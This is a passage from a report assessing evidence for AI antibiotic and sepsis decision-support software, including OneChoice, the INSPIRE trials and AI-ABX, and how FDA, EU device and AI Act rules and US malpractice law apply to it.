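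That verdict is hard to reconcile with how often physicians chose a regimen OneChoice had listed. Their choice matched one of the software's four options in 96.1% of evaluations, or about 352, and matched the first option in 273. So in roughly 79 of the 93 disagreements, the physician chose one of OneChoice's listed alternatives. Either the reviewers judged these physicians too harshly, or the alternatives were much worse than the first choice, in which case a physician who moves down the list for a good reason may end up prescribing a poor drug.

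The outside panel in the urinary study is a clear improvement over judging by co-authors. It preferred the software's regimen in 102 of 110 disagreements and the physician's in 8, and the split was similar when the physician was a specialist (22 of 24). The panel's percentage was almost the same as the co-authors', so bias among the co-authors probably does not explain all of the first result.

The panel's verdicts also have limits. The results have no category for two acceptable answers, so one regimen had to be judged better even when the two differed only by two days in duration. The experts had already assessed the same cases for an earlier comparison of OneChoice with general language models. It is unclear from the article whether they judged each physician's regimen afresh for this study or the researchers compared it with the panel's earlier answers. Nobody outside the group checked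 the cases in which physician and software agreed, and both could have been wrong in some of them.

In both studies, specialists agreed with OneChoice more often than other physicians did. This is modest evidence that its advice resembles specialist practice, which is expected because specialists working for Arkstone wrote the advice.

### Why agreement shows neither benefit nor reliance

The more often a physician and the software would independently choose the same regimen, the fewer patients the software can help. Suppose they would agree for 75 of 100 patients. The software can then help only the other 25, and only if the physician switches to the recommended regimen and the switch is an improvement.

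Agreement also doesn't measure reliance, which is a change in what the physician would otherwise have done. To measure reliance, researchers have to compare choices made with and without the advice, as the sepsis experiment with critical care physicians did. With advice, only about a quarter of the physicians' decisions matched the recommendation exactly, but that was more than three times the rate without it, so the advice influenced them. The Lima study had no comparison group, so its 74.6% agreement rate doesn't show whether the advice changed any decisions.

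In the bacteraemia study, reviewers thought the physician had used a carbapenem needlessly in 10 of the 93 disagreements. These findings came from a survey about patients whose treatment had long since ended, so no prescription changed. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that OneChoice reduced inappropriate antibiotic use, particularly unnecessary carbapenems.

### What physicians said, and how early the advice came

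An earlier survey, *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025), did show physicians the advice. It presented bacteraemia cases with OneChoice's recommendations to 65 physicians, who completed 90 evaluations. The physicians described the information as helpful in all 90 evaluations and said that it made the decision easier in 97.8%. They agreed with the advice in 87.8% and reported that it led to a change of treatment in 68.9%.

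Since 79 evaluations reported agreement and 62 reported a change, at least 51 must have reported both. In those cases, the physician apparently agreed with the software after changing the treatment because of it, so the 87.8% partly reflects the advice's influence and is not an independent check on it. The changes were also hypothetical, because the physicians were answering questions about written cases. The developer's staff ran the survey, and people tend to give more favorable answers about a product in that situation.

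Infectious disease specialists agreed least often in this survey, in only 2 of 6 evaluations, but most often in the later studies. Six evaluations are too few to show a real reversal. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues attribute the low figure to the specialists' expertise and to factors the software does not consider. If they are right, the high agreement among other physicians is less reassuring, because those physicians may have overlooked the same factors.

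In the speed study, researchers generated two OneChoice recommendations for each of 117 cases of bacteraemia, one from rapid molecular results and another after adding susceptibility results. The first was ready after a median of 16.81 hours and the second after 46.32, a difference of about 29 hours. The two recommendations agreed in 80.3% of cases, and in 95% of those caused by *E. coli*.

Most of this gain comes from the molecular test, because the software cannot make a recommendation until it has the test result. In the remaining 19.7% of cases (about 23 of 117), the recommendation changed once the susceptibility results arrived, mostly because the molecular test could not detect some kinds of resistance, so a physician who acts on the early report also has to check the later one. The study measured when a report was available, but not when patients received a better drug or whether more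 of them survived.

### The INSPIRE trials

The best evidence that software can change antibiotic prescribing comes from four trials at HCA Healthcare, a large private chain of US community hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned hospitals to routine stewardship or to a programme built around a computer prompt. They assigned hospitals instead of patients because a physician who learned from the prompt would also treat her other patients differently.

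*Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue*, by Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, describes how the prompt worked for skin infections. The prompt could appear when a physician ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic within 72 hours of admission for a patient outside intensive care. The software then estimated the risk that the patient had an organism requiring that drug, such as MRSA for vancomycin. If the risk was below 10%, a window recommended a standard antibiotic. The physician could switch to cefazolin with one click or override the prompt and keep the original order.

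The risk estimates came from a model that repeatedly splits patients into groups with higher and lower risk. The researchers built it from records of 195,040 earlier admissions and considered more than 60 variables, including past cultures, recent antibiotics, other illnesses and how common resistant organisms were at the hospital.

The main outcome was days of broad-spectrum therapy in the first three days in hospital. Each drug counted separately, so two broad-spectrum drugs given on all three days made six days of therapy. The designs in the table come from *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, a later analysis of the same trials. AlGain and colleagues give the results for pneumonia and urinary infection.

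| Infection | Hospitals | Months before / with the prompt | Reduction in broad-spectrum days, compared with routine stewardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 59 | 18 / 15 | 28.4% |
| Urinary infection | 59 | 18 / 15 | 17.4% |
| Skin infection | 92 | 12 / 12 | 27.5% |
| Abdominal infection | 92 | 12 / 12 | About 35% |

The skin trial included 118,562 admissions. The share of patients who received any broad-spectrum drug fell from 55.4% to 43.0% in the hospitals with the prompt and from 57.0% to 56.0% in the others. The trial assigned hospitals at random and measured real prescriptions for a large number of patients, so chance or a general trend towards narrower drugs is very unlikely to explain the difference.

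The trials do not show how much of the effect came from the prompt itself, because the hospitals that used it also had site visits, webinars, monthly coaching calls instead of quarterly ones, and reports showing physicians how they prescribed. A hospital that installed only the software would probably see a smaller change.

Physicians did not always follow the prompt. The model rated more than 95% of patients with skin infections as low risk for *Pseudomonas* and other highly resistant bacteria of the same broad type, yet 43.0% of patients in the prompt hospitals still received a drug aimed at such bacteria. Some of their physicians never saw the prompt because they had entered a different reason for the antibiotic, but others must have overridden it. Fewer than 3% of the low-risk patients later had a culture that grew one of these organisms. Most of the overrides were therefore probably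 unnecessary and count as under-reliance, although physicians could not have known this about any one patient at the time.

The prompt could harm patients who appeared to be at low risk but did have a resistant organism, up to 3% of the low-risk group. Harm to so few would barely change an average over tens of thousands of patients. If 1,000 low-risk patients all received the standard drug, it might fail to cover the organism in up to 30 of them, and their physicians might not find out until the culture result arrived two or three days later.

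### How safe was the narrower treatment?

Gohil and colleagues conclude that the prompts reduced broad-spectrum treatment without increasing transfers to intensive care or time in hospital. The average stay was 6.4 days in one group and 6.5 in the other. But the researchers had set limits before the trial on how much worse the results could acceptably be, and the figures do not clearly stay within them.

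These limits were hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event happens in two groups. For transfer to intensive care, the limit was 1.1 and the estimate was 1.14 (90% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.31). For leaving hospital, where a lower ratio means a longer stay, the limit was 0.98 and the estimate was 0.99 (0.95 to 1.04). Both intervals extend past their limits, so the trial did not establish by its own standard that the prompts were as safe as routine care. Its finding of "no evidence of inferiority" is a weaker claim.

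The ratio for intensive care is above 1 because transfers fell less in the prompt hospitals than in the comparison hospitals. Chance could account for that difference, so it doesn't show that the prompts caused harm. AlGain and colleagues report no significant differences in safety in the pneumonia and urinary trials either. Giving fewer broad-spectrum drugs should spare some patients kidney damage and *C. difficile*. On balance, the prompts look like a good policy, but a moderate increase in transfers after skin infections remains possible.

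INSPIRE also provides little evidence about software like OneChoice. Its prompts appeared before the laboratory results, covered only the choice between broad and standard treatment, and recommended only the standard drug. A report that names a drug, dose and duration after the results arrive gives the physician more to check and can be wrong in more ways.

### Sepsis alerts and survival

Sepsis alerts have been in use long enough for researchers to study their effect on deaths. The alerts can save lives only by getting someone to assess and treat the patient sooner, because they do not choose an antibiotic.

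TREWS, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University, prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. In a 2022 study at five US hospitals, Adams, Henry and colleagues examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7–5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours.

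Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study measured the benefit of responding quickly rather than the benefit of installing the software. Prompt responses may also be more common on well-staffed wards, where patients would do better anyway. But clinicians may respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, which would hide some of the benefit. Statistical adjustment can correct for these differences only to the extent that they appear in the records.

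COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego, avoids some false alarms by giving no prediction for patients who differ too much from those in its training data. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments introduced it. After its introduction, in-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points (0.3–3.5) lower than expected from the earlier trend, and more patients received the recommended package of sepsis care. The study had no comparison hospitals without the software, and it ran from 2021 to 2023, when the pandemic was changing both the patients and the staffing.

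Randomised trials provide stronger evidence, but there are few of them. In their survey of physicians, Gómez de la Torre and colleagues cite randomised trials of sepsis prediction as showing a 58% reduction in deaths. That figure matches one small 2017 trial in San Francisco, in which 16 of 75 patients died with the usual monitoring and 6 of 67 died with the algorithm. If three more patients in the algorithm group had died, chance could easily have explained the difference.

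The much larger SCREEN trial, by Arabi and colleagues, introduced an electronic alert in random order across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia and included about 60,000 patients. The relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 0.85 with the alert (0.77–0.93). The alert used no machine learning, only a bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness. The strongest trial evidence that alerts save lives therefore comes from a score that a nurse could work out by hand, and it does not show that a more complex model would do better.

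### Antibiotic advice and survival

In their September 2026 review, *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues found ten eligible studies of AI advice on antibiotics for adults in hospital. Clinicians used the system to treat patients in only three of them. Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for mortality and very low for every other outcome. Several of them, including Frenkel, also wrote the OneChoice studies, two of which are among the ten.

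The count of three is probably too low, because the review leaves out the INSPIRE trials and the randomised trial of TREAT. Both systems seem to fit the review's definition of a data-driven system, and INSPIRE's prompts relied on risk models built from patient data.

The largest of the three studies tested ePNa, a pneumonia tool, in 6,848 patients at 16 US community hospitals that began using it at different times. After its introduction, the odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.49–0.79). Prescribing in line with guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and patients received their first antibiotic about eight minutes sooner.

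These changes in prescribing seem too small to explain such a large drop in deaths, since the choice of drugs improved for only about one patient in 15. But ePNa also helped physicians diagnose pneumonia and decide whom to admit. The share of patients sent home from the emergency department rose from 29.2% to 46.9%. The benefit may have come from those parts of the tool, or partly from other changes in care over the same years. ePNa's antibiotic advice came from conventional guideline rules.

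The smallest study covered iAMS, a platform for *Staphylococcus aureus* bloodstream infections at a hospital in Taiwan. Among patients with MRSA, the average stay fell from 35.6 to 23.3 days after its introduction. One-year survival was 70.9%, compared with 53.3% before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had 252 patients and no comparison group from the same period, so the software's effect can't be separated from that of other changes at the hospital.

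### The AI-ABX trial

The third study, AI-ABX, is a randomised trial at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei. The hospital's laboratory identifies bacteria by mass spectrometry, which measures the pattern of molecules in a sample. The trial's software uses the same pattern to predict resistance about a day before susceptibility testing finishes.

*Implementing an AI-enhanced clinical decision support system for Stenotrophomonas maltophilia* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presented the results of AI-ABX in October 2025. *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia* is a bacterium that resists many antibiotics and mostly infects the lungs of patients who are already very ill. Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues report that 400 clinicians, half of them with the software, managed 1,600 infections. Within 14 days, 92 of 800 patients (11.5%) died in the software group and 121 of 800 (15.1%) in the other group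 (p = 0.03). If the effect is real, the software prevented one death for every 28 patients.

There are good reasons to doubt the reported difference in deaths among patients with *Stenotrophomonas*. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing a new AI tool to improve antibiotic prescriptions* (2024), lists physicians' confidence in their prescriptions as the main outcome. The other outcomes were also physicians' own ratings, on matters such as satisfaction and efficiency. The registration doesn't list deaths or any restriction to *Stenotrophomonas*. Researchers who look at outcomes they did not name in advance are more likely to find a difference by chance. Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues rated the trial's overall risk of bias as high, mainly because of its surveys, but rated the risk from selective reporting as low because the trial was registered. That second rating seems too low, at least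 for deaths, because they were not a registered outcome.

The finding is also statistically fragile. The trial randomised clinicians, who treated four patients each on average, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. A test that treats all 1,600 patients as independent gives the reported p-value of 0.03. If outcomes among a clinician's patients were even modestly correlated (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the p-value would be about 0.06.

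The effect is surprisingly large too. If learning about resistance a day earlier changed the drug for a third of the patients, mortality in that third would have to fall by about 11 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 3.6. The number of patients also seems high. If all 1,600 infections occurred between July 2024 and the trial's end in mid-January 2025, one hospital saw about eight new infections a day with an uncommon organism.

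The result is worth testing again at several hospitals, with deaths as the registered main outcome. The same hospital has registered a similar trial of MRSA software with ISRCTN, *Testing a new AI tool to quickly identify MRSA*, but it again relies on physicians' ratings, such as satisfaction and efficiency.

### Why a benefit or a harm is hard to detect

Antibiotic advice can save a life only if the physician would have chosen an inadequate drug, the advice is right, the physician follows it, and the patient survives because of the better drug. Few cases meet all these conditions. Suppose 15% of patients die with usual care, the advice replaces an inactive drug with an active one in 5% of patients, and this lowers their risk of death by 5 percentage points. Overall mortality then falls from 15% to 14.75%. A trial would need about 320,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting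 that difference. A trial that finds no difference in deaths therefore doesn't show that the advice is useless, and a small trial that finds a large difference needs close checking.

Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues found no reported harm from the three systems in clinical use, but they add that the studies did not fully record harms or the consequences of false recommendations. If wrong advice killed one patient in 2,000, none of these three studies could have detected it from the number of deaths.

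Researchers could learn more by tracking what happens to wrong recommendations. They would need to record each recommendation, what the physician planned before seeing it, what she then prescribed, and what the culture later showed. If 500 out of 10,000 recommendations were wrong and physicians stopped 200 of them, the catch rate would be 40%, give or take about four points. INSPIRE included far more patients than that, so a large hospital chain could collect enough data.

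## When the law treats the software as a medical device

The FDA reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, as it did with Sepsis ImmunoScore. Decision-support software needs no such review if it falls outside US law's definition of a device. One condition for falling outside is that a physician can check the software's advice.

### The four US criteria

Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the four criteria in that law. Software is Non-Device CDS, and so not a medical device, only if it meets all four:

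1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

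The criteria depend on what the developer intends the software to do, so software presumably does not fail the fourth criterion just because busy physicians sign its recommendations without reading them.

Software for nurses and pharmacists can qualify for the exclusion because they count as health care professionals, but software that advises patients directly is a device. The health secretary can also bring excluded software back under device law if, after notice and a comment period, the secretary finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

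### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

FDA has changed its interpretation of the criteria, which have stayed the same since 2016. After two drafts, it published its first final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in 2022. It revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January that removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from two pages.

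| Point | 2022 guidance | Guidance of 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised list of treatments | Can meet the third criterion | Can meet the third criterion |
| One specific treatment | Fails the third criterion | Still fails it, but FDA intends enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails the third criterion | FDA intends enforcement discretion if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
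| Time-critical advice | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Automation bias | Mainly under the third criterion, with a warning about single outputs | Under the fourth criterion, without that warning |
| Account of how the software works | Its logic or methods | Its general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

The most important change for antibiotic reports concerns the third criterion. FDA accepts software that lists treatment options, even in order of preference. In one of its examples, software reads a glaucoma diagnosis from the record and gives the professional a prioritised list of treatments. Software that gives a specific treatment output or directive fails the criterion, because FDA regards it as directing the professional's judgement rather than supporting it. In 2022, FDA applied this reasoning to a program that named one chemotherapy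 drug from a diagnosis and a biopsy. The program was a device, even though an oncologist would still have had to prescribe the drug. Stating that the physician makes the final decision is therefore not enough to take software out of device law.

Under this reading, the law firm Covington points out, developers seemed to need a list of options for every case, even when only one was clinically appropriate. A developer could comply by padding the list with poor options. In 2026, FDA responded with enforcement discretion, a stated intention not to enforce requirements that legally apply.

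### Enforcement discretion is not an exemption

Software that relies on this policy still fails the third criterion and is therefore a device. The law firm Cooley, however, tells clients in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that software that gives a single recommendation can now count as non-device CDS. FDA's text does not support that as a general rule. At a public briefing in March 2026, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official again described such software as failing the third criterion.

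In a new example that comes closer to Cooley's version, FDA now accepts that software meets the third criterion when it notifies a professional that a patient belongs to the population for which the agency approved a particular chemotherapy drug. The agency apparently distinguishes between stating that a patient fits the drug's label and directing the physician to give it, though a busy physician might not notice much difference.

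Enforcement discretion is easier to withdraw than an exemption. Ending an exemption takes a new law or a formal finding by the health secretary, whereas FDA's guidance does not bind the agency and creates no rights. FDA's 2019 draft offered enforcement discretion for some low-risk software, whether intended for professionals or patients, but the 2022 guidance left it out. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Significantly Revised Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* (2022) warned that developers who had relied on the draft in good faith might face closer scrutiny. FDA issued the 2026 revision without a formal comment period, as Covington notes, and could do the same with the next one.

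FDA also does not define "clinically appropriate". The term could limit discretion to cases where no other treatment would be acceptable, or it could also cover software that names the best of several acceptable treatments. One of FDA's examples suggests the narrower reading, because the program may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Another suggests the broader reading, because the program assigns patients with chronic back pain to either conservative care or a surgical specialist, a choice on which competent physicians can differ.

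The two readings lead to very different results for antibiotics. Even specialists disagreed over penicillin in the MYCIN evaluation. Nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin are both conventional treatments for a simple bladder infection like the one Mary Johnson may have. Under the strict reading, a program that named only one of them would not qualify for discretion.

### FDA's antibiotic example

FDA nevertheless illustrates the policy with a program that recommends a specific FDA-approved antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion for this program.

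The example shows the kind of software FDA had in mind, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a given recommendation qualifies. Aneesh Deoras, the FDA official who presented it in March, said that the policy applies "assuming" that the program fails only the third criterion and has one clinically appropriate output. He did not explain how a developer would establish this from symptoms, hospital stays and past prescriptions. Before a culture, those three inputs will often leave several reasonable drugs to choose from.

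In FDA's next version of the example, the same program also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections, and it remains a device on which FDA will focus its oversight. Faruq and Deoras (2026) mark this version as failing the first criterion in their slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Spectroscopy measures how a sample interacts with light or other radiation. The result is a curve that a physician usually cannot interpret by eye, so she cannot check the software's reading of it the way she can check a recent hospital stay by asking the patient.

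The software in the Taipei trial, which reads mass spectrometry patterns, would raise the same problem under US law. A program that receives only the species name is in a different position because the laboratory's own equipment has already made the identification.

### Why time-critical advice fails the fourth criterion

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give:

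- the intended use, users and patients;
- the inputs it needs, and how to obtain them;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

This information helps only if the physician has time to read it. FDA therefore does not consider software to meet the criterion if it is for a critical, time-sensitive decision. The agency adds that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, because the user cannot adequately consider other information.

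For example, FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that uses the same information to predict the risk over the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion. FDA also lists software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm as a device.

However, 24 hours is not a fixed limit. Deoras said in March that software that warns of harm within a day does not necessarily fail, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. FDA has not said where the limit lies, a gap Covington had already noted in the 2022 guidance.

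Antibiotic treatment falls on both sides of any such limit, because septic shock needs treatment at once, while a stable patient with a bladder infection can often wait for a phone call. The same laboratory report could reach physicians treating either patient. Since the criterion depends on intended use, a developer could state that its report is not for emergencies, but this would not stop a physician in an emergency department from using it. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) stresses that product claims are central to how FDA applies the guidance, so a company that advertises its software's speed in sepsis would have trouble arguing that it did not intend urgent use.

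The rule sensibly requires a regulator's review where physicians are least able to check the software's advice themselves. Its weakness is the assumption that physicians will check when they have time. The clinicians in the Imperial study rarely opened the AI's explanations, even though they were not facing an emergency. FDA writes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion, but Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations for such testing. A company can therefore meet the criterion by giving physicians the means to review its advice, without measuring how many wrong recommendations they catch.

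### What happened to the passage on automation bias

In the 2022 guidance, FDA discussed automation bias mainly under the third criterion and gave two reasons for concern, urgency and the number of options. FDA wrote that the bias may be more likely if software provides a single output instead of a list, because the user is more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. This was FDA's most direct statement on whether a report should put forward only one regimen.

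Law firms disagree about how the 2026 revision changed this passage. Sheppard Mullin tells clients that FDA removed the discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, "walking back these factors". Cooley reports that FDA moved automation bias to the fourth criterion, and Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) says that FDA moved time-critical decisions there.

The later pages of the guidance show that Cooley and Mondaq are right about the move. Under the fourth criterion, FDA still defines automation bias, distinguishes following incorrect advice from failing to act without a prompt, and considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision. The examples at the end changed to match. FDA described the sepsis alarm as failing the third criterion in 2022 and the third or fourth in 2026. Sheppard Mullin's account is accurate only for the pages on the third criterion.

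But when FDA moved the passage, it left the warning about single outputs out of the 2026 text. The omission is consistent with the new policy, since it would be hard for FDA to call single outputs a particular risk while declining to enforce the law against some of them.

FDA's deletion of the warning does not seem to reflect new evidence. In 2022, the agency supported the warning with one 2004 conference paper published by an aeronautics institute, which it now cites for the point about urgency. Cooley criticises the agency for relying on such an old source. The few experiments on single recommendations do not settle the matter for antibiotics, so neither the original warning nor its removal has strong support.

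### Applying the criteria to a report built on molecular results

In their April 2026 bacteraemia study, OneChoice's developers, Gómez de la Torre and colleagues, state that the software is "currently classified as a clinical decision support tool" and has neither FDA approval as a medical device nor CE marking, the European mark of conformity. This does not show whether the law requires either. A developer who is unsure can ask FDA for a formal determination. Without one, an outsider cannot answer all the questions that a report of this type raises.

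The first criterion depends on what the software takes as input. Many molecular tests produce a fluorescent signal that strengthens as a machine copies DNA. Software that turns this signal into "*E. coli* detected" fails the criterion, but software that receives the finished result may pass, since FDA treats a single, clinically meaningful test result as medical information.

Genetic results are harder to classify. FDA regards both a DNA sequence and a file listing its variants as patterns, so a program that recommends drugs from such a file is a device. But FDA does not regard a program as a device if a professional enters the mutation found by an FDA-authorised lung cancer test and the program lists the approved drugs for it. A report line such as "ESBL gene detected" looks more like the lung cancer result than a sequence file, but FDA gives no example involving bacterial resistance genes.

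Software may not meet the second criterion if it uses results from tests that FDA has not cleared. FDA generally accepts results from test devices as medical information if the laboratory uses the test according to its FDA-required labelling. Many laboratories, however, run molecular tests that they developed themselves and that FDA has not cleared. FDA does not state that software using results from these tests must fail the criterion. It also accepts patient information whose relevance to care is supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", and some resistance genes would probably qualify. The presence of *Actinobaculum schaalii* in Mary Johnson's urine is less certain to qualify, since it may reflect colonisation rather than infection.

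Whether OneChoice meets the third criterion depends largely on whether FDA would see its output as one recommendation or a list. Arkstone has described OneChoice as guiding physicians to "a singular treatment regimen" and promises "One recommendation, sent with every result" on its home page, but the sample reports also show alternatives. FDA does not discuss layout, so a preferred regimen with alternatives below it could count as a prioritised list, which meets the criterion, or as a specific treatment output with some extra text.

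A developer would find it hard to argue both that the alternatives are real options and that the software qualifies for enforcement discretion for single outputs, which does not apply when more than one treatment is clinically appropriate. If only one treatment is appropriate, the report should not list alternatives. The argument is easier when the alternatives are for a different diagnosis, as two of the three on Mary Johnson's report are, but then the software has left the diagnosis open.

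FDA's antibiotic example is also less specific than a typical report, because it names an antibiotic "agent" but not the dose, interval or duration. Some of these details depart from the drug's label, as a five-day course of nitrofurantoin does. Such a departure may be acceptable if it follows a clinical guideline, since guidelines also count as medical information, but FDA does not address this.

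The fourth criterion depends on what the physician can see. Arkstone cites FDA's guidance to explain why its OneChoice Plus report shows the inputs, the clinical rationale, supporting literature and a table called MedsMatrix. Arkstone says this table compares how well different drugs cover the organisms found. FDA asks for this kind of material, but its examples of software that counts as a device show that it may not be enough. In one, a program gives a prioritised list of depression treatments and clearly identifies the patient information it used. It is still a device because the physician cannot read the full studies behind the list or see which of them best match her patient.

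An antibiotic report might have a similar gap if it left out validation results or didn't disclose missing inputs. FDA recommends telling the physician about missing data. If the software replaced a missing diagnosis code with a typical one, or assumed normal kidney function, the report would presumably have to make this clear. FDA does not specify whether a footnote is enough, but it asks developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

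Urgency is also relevant to the fourth criterion. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues write that OneChoice is designed to shorten the delay between detecting a pathogen and starting treatment, which they call particularly critical in "time-sensitive infections such as sepsis". This description makes it harder to treat the time available for review as a side issue, although a journal article is not a product label and the OneChoice report may be used to correct a treatment already under way.

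### The European Union

The EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) has no equivalent of Non-Device CDS. Software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients is generally a device, even if a physician makes every decision. The EU's highest court took this view under the previous law in *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), holding that software which uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. FDA, by contrast, lists alerts about drug interactions and allergies among its examples of Non-Device CDS, provided that the physician can review their basis.

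Since the software is usually a device anyway, the main question in Europe is its risk class. Rule 11 of the regulation assigns software by the harm that a decision based on its information could cause:

| Possible consequence of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration of health | III |
| Serious deterioration of health, or surgery | IIb |
| Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

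In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it can carry the CE mark. A wrong drug for a simple bladder infection might point to class IIa, but a wrong drug for a bloodstream infection can kill, so a manufacturer whose software covers both would have to classify it by the more serious use. Software driven mainly by laboratory results may instead come under the EU's separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which has its own classes. For a report based on a urine test, the first question is therefore which law applies.

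The EU's AI Act (2024) adds more duties. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The Act also names automation bias, which they must be able to stay aware of, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

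In the United States, a physician's ability to review the software's advice can keep the software from being regulated as a medical device. EU law instead makes human oversight one of the duties that apply once software is regulated as a device.

Article 14 does not guarantee effective oversight, either. Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since a warning to double-check did not protect most students in the Australian prescribing experiment. Requiring competent overseers could do more, but a nursing home that buys the software because it has no infectious disease specialist will struggle to meet that requirement in full.

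Some antibiotic programs may not count as AI systems under the Act. The definition requires the system to infer its outputs from its inputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A library of expert-approved regimens is close to that boundary. Device law would apply to it either way.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as their starting date for AI in medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices.

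### Software that prescribes without a physician

Some proposals would remove the physician's decision. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. The AI would need both the state's authorisation to prescribe and the FDA's approval, clearance or authorisation.

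In January 2026, Utah's Department of Commerce announced a narrower pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the software could then issue renewals in that class without a physician approving each one.

Software whose recommendations do not go to a professional can hardly meet the third or fourth criterion in FDA's guidance on decision support. The third requires a recommendation to a professional, and the fourth requires that the professional can review its basis. Covington observes that the guidance does not address AI-generated prescription renewals. It also does not cover language models separately, although Deoras said in March that a program based on one may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review.

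FDA has since begun to consider the question. On 18 August 2026, it issued a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on medical devices that use generative AI and asked how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says the paper organises risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports this approach but wants it refined. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that FDA received hundreds of comments.

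Software that prints an antibiotic recommendation acts with little independence, but an error can be serious. A system that renews a prescription for a blood-pressure tablet acts with much more independence, though the decision is often easier because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug. A system that issued a first antibiotic prescription by itself would rank high on both independence and the seriousness of an error. It would have to determine whether Mary Johnson was ill at all, and nobody would see her before she took the first dose.

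## Who is liable when the advice is followed or rejected

When a United States court has to decide who pays for harm to a patient after antibiotic treatment, it usually holds the physician liable. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) notes that malpractice law generally assigns negligence to physicians even when AI was involved, while developers face limited exposure and hospitals may share the risk.

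There is no known court decision on advice from antibiotic software. Patients may still have complained, because most malpractice claims settle out of public view. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, observes in *Will Courts Hold Physicians Accountable for AI Decisions?* that early cases involving medical AI still rest on traditional principles.

### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, that the physician breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury. The parties usually dispute breach and causation.

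A physician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent physician in the same specialty would do with the resources available. Courts rely on expert witnesses to establish that standard. A physician who meets it can still be wrong without being negligent. Many states also protect a physician who did what a respectable minority of her colleagues would have done, which helps in a field where specialists often disagree.

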